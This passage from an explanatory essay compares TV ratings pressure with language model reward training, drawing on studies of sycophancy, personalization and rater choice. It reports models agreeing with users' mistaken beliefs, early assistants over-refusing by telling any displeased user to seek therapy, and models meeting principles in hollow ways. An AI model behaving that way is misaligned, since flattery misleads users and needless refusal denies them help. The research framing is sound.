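Two other studies support this, but their evidence is weaker. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person next time, though the researchers asked them immediately afterwards. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported growing dependence on AI over more than a year, while both their positive and negative feelings about it faded, but the study can't establish what caused the change.

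These experiments follow audiences, but none shows how developers respond to a score over many years. Media history is most useful here because it suggests what to look for. Researchers could detect the effect of the sweeps by comparing those weeks with the rest of the year. Similarly, an auditor could compare a model's behavior on the kinds of task that public tests cover with its behavior on useful tasks they leave out.

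### Other sources of reward and fixed principles

Media industries have tried to limit the influence of audience size, and some of their methods have rough counterparts in language model training. Subscriptions let a channel survive on a small audience that cares enough to pay. Developers can likewise base the model's reward on something other than average approval, such as a program that checks the answer.

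Checking answers removes the advantage of merely sounding right, and the Olmo 3 model trained directly on checkable rewards kept most of the variety in its output. But this method can still narrow a model's output. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) suggests that a model may come to rely too heavily on solutions it could already produce, and proposes a different KL penalty that trains it to keep producing its earlier range of solutions.

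A public-service duty requires a broadcaster to show certain programs even if few people watch them. The closest counterpart in model training is a set of fixed principles that an AI judge applies to every answer, whatever raters prefer. How well this works depends on the principles and on how the judge interprets them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because an AI judge was likely to interpret them as reasons to agree with the user. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasizing the values increased sycophancy, meaning agreement when the model should have objected, by 2.95 percentage points. Values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others,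 so emphasizing a value doesn't generally make a model sycophantic, although emphasizing a kind-sounding one can.

A model can also satisfy a principle in an unhelpful way, much as a broadcaster could meet a quota for serious programs by airing them when few people watch. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that many of the researchers' early models gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Refusing was an easier way to be harmless than giving a careful answer. Training on more prompts that called for helpfulness partly solved the problem.

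### Serving smaller audiences

Cable television let networks aim at smaller audiences instead of making every program for everyone. There is a good case for tailoring language models to smaller groups too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated their answers. In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

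Adapting answers to each user requires a predictor of individual taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on pairs of good answers, only one of which met a particular user's needs. The best model chose correctly 76% of the time in its best subject area. It had no information about the user, so it must have relied on preferences that many people share. Human evaluators rated the answers that didn't meet those needs somewhat less helpful in general, at about 4.4 out of 5 on average compared with 4.9 for the others, which may have made the test easier. Reward models designed for personalization reached at most 68%, but the data contained only one question per user, which didn't suit their design.

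A chatbot can also ask what the user wants. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, use a mathematical model with two groups of users who have opposite tastes. Suppose a travel plan has 10 details, 70% of users belong to the larger group, and each user departs from their group's taste on an average of one detail in ten. If the chatbot asks nothing, it should plan for the majority:

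| Questions asked | Details right for the majority | Details right for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 8.4 | 8.4 |

One question gives the chatbot a good idea of which group the user belongs to. Users in the majority do slightly worse, because one who has a single unusual preference may get the other group's plan. Even if answering the question is as bad for a user as one wrong detail, the average user is better off.

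Giving a chatbot more information about a user can make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user's profile directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often on average. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, while a long neutral text slightly reduced it, so the models may be responding partly to a personal tone and not only to facts about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. Unlike a cable channel, which can flatter the tastes of a whole group, a chatbot can agree with one person's mistaken belief about a particular illness.

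Sorting users into demographic groups, as advertisers do with television audiences, would probably capture little of the difference in their judgments. According to Prolific, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge answers.

### Protecting creators and choosing raters

A network can protect a show's creators by ignoring a bad test or by not testing the show at all. There is little evidence that this produces better shows. *Seinfeld* was kept after a weak test but then changed a great deal, and The WB dropped pilot testing but brought it back about a year later.

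Developers can give more weight to expert raters, who may catch errors that ordinary users miss. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update. But training on experts' ratings still optimizes the model for a score. The KL penalty is a closer counterpart to protecting creators, because it limits how much any score can change the model.

The choice of raters seems to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters in different datasets preferred the more agreeable of two answers. On Chatbot Arena, when a user had made an unjustified moral or personal claim, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, with raters from five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The prompts, answers and instructions also differed,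 so the raters may not account for the whole gap.

Experts are also a small group with tastes of their own. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated what would happen if 100 people chose one model for everyone in the American sample. When all 100 were white, the chosen model suited the whole population at least as well as one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited people who weren't white less well. A panel of specialists could make medical answers more accurate and still be a poor guide to what most people want from a story.
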